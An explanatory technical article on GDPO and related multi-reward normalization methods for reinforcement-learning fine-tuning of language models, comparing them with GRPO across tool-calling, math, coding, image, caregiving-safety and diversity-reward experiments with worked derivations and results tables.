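Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, published GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) in January 2026. It works as follows:

1. Sample G responses to each prompt and score every response on each reward.
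2. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Multiply the results by their weights and add them up for each response.
4. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Use the result as the advantage of every token in the response.

The mean is already zero in step 4 because every normalized reward averages zero within its group, so the step only divides all advantages by one number. Without it, the advantages would grow with the number of rewards. For example, five unrelated rewards that vary in every group would give a standard deviation of about 2.2. When Liu and colleagues left out this step, some runs failed to converge. Step 4 uses the same divisor for all rewards and prompts, so it preserves the reweighting from step 2.

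### Tool calling, mathematics and code

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with four responses per prompt. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. The results are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
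| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The difference in scale between the two rewards is a likelier cause of the 0 percent than lost information, since GRPO without division preserves more distinctions between totals than ordinary GRPO. When all four responses are equally correct and only their format differs, ordinary GRPO enlarges the format gap to the size a correctness gap would have. Without division, the format gap is at most 1, while correctness gaps can reach 6. GDPO may have helped mainly by putting both rewards on the same scale. Fixed weights might also have achieved this, but none of the three versions tested them.

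Scale cannot explain the mathematics results, because both rewards were 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training used about 40,000 problems and 16 responses per prompt. On AIME 2024, the models had these accuracies, with the share of responses over the limit in parentheses:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
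| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and produced fewer overlong responses. With the 1.5B model, it was more accurate than GRPO on all four easier benchmarks, but results for the two larger models were mixed. The 1.5B model reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and overlong responses were rare after that. Normalizing each reward separately penalizes rare failures heavily, which is consistent with GDPO's lower rate of overlong responses.

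Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit, under either method. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. GDPO now reached 57.7 percent on AIME with 12.3 percent of responses over the limit, and GRPO reached 53.3 percent with 29.2 percent over. The new reward raised GDPO's AIME score by 4.6 points, more than switching from GRPO to GDPO had raised it with the original reward.

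In the coding experiment, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks when training used two rewards, one for passing tests and one for length. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO lowered the share of overlong responses by 2.7 to 4.1 points and the share of programs with bugs by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

### Later tests

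Hu and colleagues compared the two orders on programming with seven rewards, ranging from valid syntax to speed. They also tested their own method, CorrGRPO, which adds first but divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations between rewards instead of the covariances. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Qwen2.5-Coder | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
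|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO only at 7B. CorrGRPO keeps the stated weights within each group, so its results suggest that good performance on several rewards does not require normalizing each one separately. With a single reward, the correlation sum is 1 and CorrGRPO reduces to subtracting the mean. Its gains may therefore come partly from not dividing by the spread of the rewards, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of the correlations.

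Two image studies also adopted GDPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on either of two rewards alone lowered the other. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5 percent and PickScore, a score that predicts human preference, by 3.5 percent. Ye and colleagues report that GDPO beat GRPO on their caption rewards. Their largest gains over the untrained models come from their full training method, which also includes new rewards and a length rule.

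*What Broke & Why* reports worse results. A run with five separately normalized rewards failed, and three variants crashed or learned nothing. It attributes the problem to the secondary rewards diluting the signal for correctness, and recommends giving those rewards only to correct answers, much as Liu and colleagues did with length. One of the runs ran out of memory, so not every failure is evidence against separate normalization.

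### Safety as one reward among five

Dilution matters most when one of the rewards is for safety. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to talk with simulated dementia patients. Their GDPO baseline normalized safety as one of five rewards, so a dangerous conversation could still get a positive advantage if it scored well on the other four.

If one of ten conversations is unsafe, its normalized safety reward is −3, but being one standard deviation above average on the other rewards adds 4, for a total of +1. If five of the ten are unsafe, the safety reward of each unsafe conversation is −1, and if nine are unsafe, it is −0.33. The penalty for an unsafe conversation therefore shrinks as unsafe conversations become more common.

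Song and colleagues replaced this with a veto, which gives every unsafe conversation an advantage of −16 regardless of its other rewards. Their full method also gives rewards for each turn and replaces standardization with ranks:

| Training | Unsafe conversations | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Full method | 2.1% | 0.82 |

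GDPO was safer than GRPO, but most of the remaining improvement came from removing safety from the sum.

They introduced ranks because one unusual conversation can make the advantages of all the tied conversations negative. If nine conversations have a reward of 0 and one has a reward of 1, standardization gives −0.33 and +3. Their ranks give −0.11 and +1, a third as large. Ranking still penalizes the tied conversations in this case, but it stops a rare event in one reward from outweighing all the other rewards. Adding ranks alone to GDPO raised caregiving quality from 0.74 to 0.77.

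### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some rewards depend on the other responses in the group, such as a diversity bonus for differing from them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that with such rewards, even subtracting the group mean changes the optimization target.

Leaving a response's own reward out of the group mean normally makes the mean a harmless baseline. With a diversity bonus, however, an unusual answer also raises the rewards of the responses it differs from, and so raises the mean that the code subtracts from its own reward. Let own(y) be the expected reward of response y, and ext(y) the total expected reward of the other G−1 responses when y is in the group. Then

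$$\text{group's average reward: } \mathrm{own}(y)+\mathrm{ext}(y),\qquad \text{GRPO: } \mathrm{own}(y)-\frac{1}{G-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y)$$

are the quantities that the expected updates favour. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every response and has no effect. For a bonus based on differences between pairs, GRPO keeps only a fraction (G−2)/(2(G−1)) of the intended weight, which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus, so it cancels. Normalizing the bonus separately, as GDPO does, would not help there, because its standard deviation is zero.

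### How division moves the final policy

Gao and colleagues worked through a case with four possible answers, of quality 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each response's reward is the quality of its answer plus the share of the other responses that gave a different answer. Average reward is highest when the model gives the best answer 54 percent of the time. With groups of four, GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation settles at giving the best answer 87.5 percent of the time. Adding the division lowers this to 68.6 percent.

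With a fixed reward and a single prompt, division would not move the optimum, because the better answer wins in every mixed group. Here the winner depends on the mix. At both of GRPO's settling points, only the best two answers remain, so a group can mix them in three ways:

| Best and second-best answers in the group | Reward of best | Reward of second-best | Push towards best, no division | Push towards best, with division |
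|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 | −0.031 | −0.433 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 0.219 | 0.433 |

In the first row, the second-best answer wins by a small margin, and division magnifies that narrow win about 14 times. It magnifies the best answer's wins only two to four times. If the policy gives the best answer with probability p and the other with q = 1 − p, training settles where the pushes balance:

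$$4p^3q\,(0.433)=6p^2q^2\,(0.5)+4pq^3\,(0.433)$$

The solution is p = 0.686 with division and 0.875 without it. In this example, division happens to bring the policy closer to the intended 54 percent, but the shift varies irregularly with group size. It is zero for groups of three, almost zero for six, and 0.08 for eight.

To check these predictions, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 128 multiple-choice prompts for 500 steps. The model answered with one letter, so they could read its exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. With division, the probability of the best answer ended at 69.5 percent in groups of four and 71.7 percent in groups of eight, close to the predicted 68.6 and 71.3 percent. Twelve runs without division also ended close to their predicted policies, and results on held-out prompts were nearly the same.

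Division did not help on a more realistic task, in which the model had to reproduce how people in a given country answered survey questions. The reward penalized repeating another response's answer. The table shows the squared error on new questions, which was 0.197 before training:

| Training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | 0.491 | 0.181 |
| GRPO with division | 0.508 | 0.207 |
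| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 |

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO as a correction. It credits each response with G times the change that response makes to the group's average reward, and it omits the division. With groups of two, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, with or without the division.
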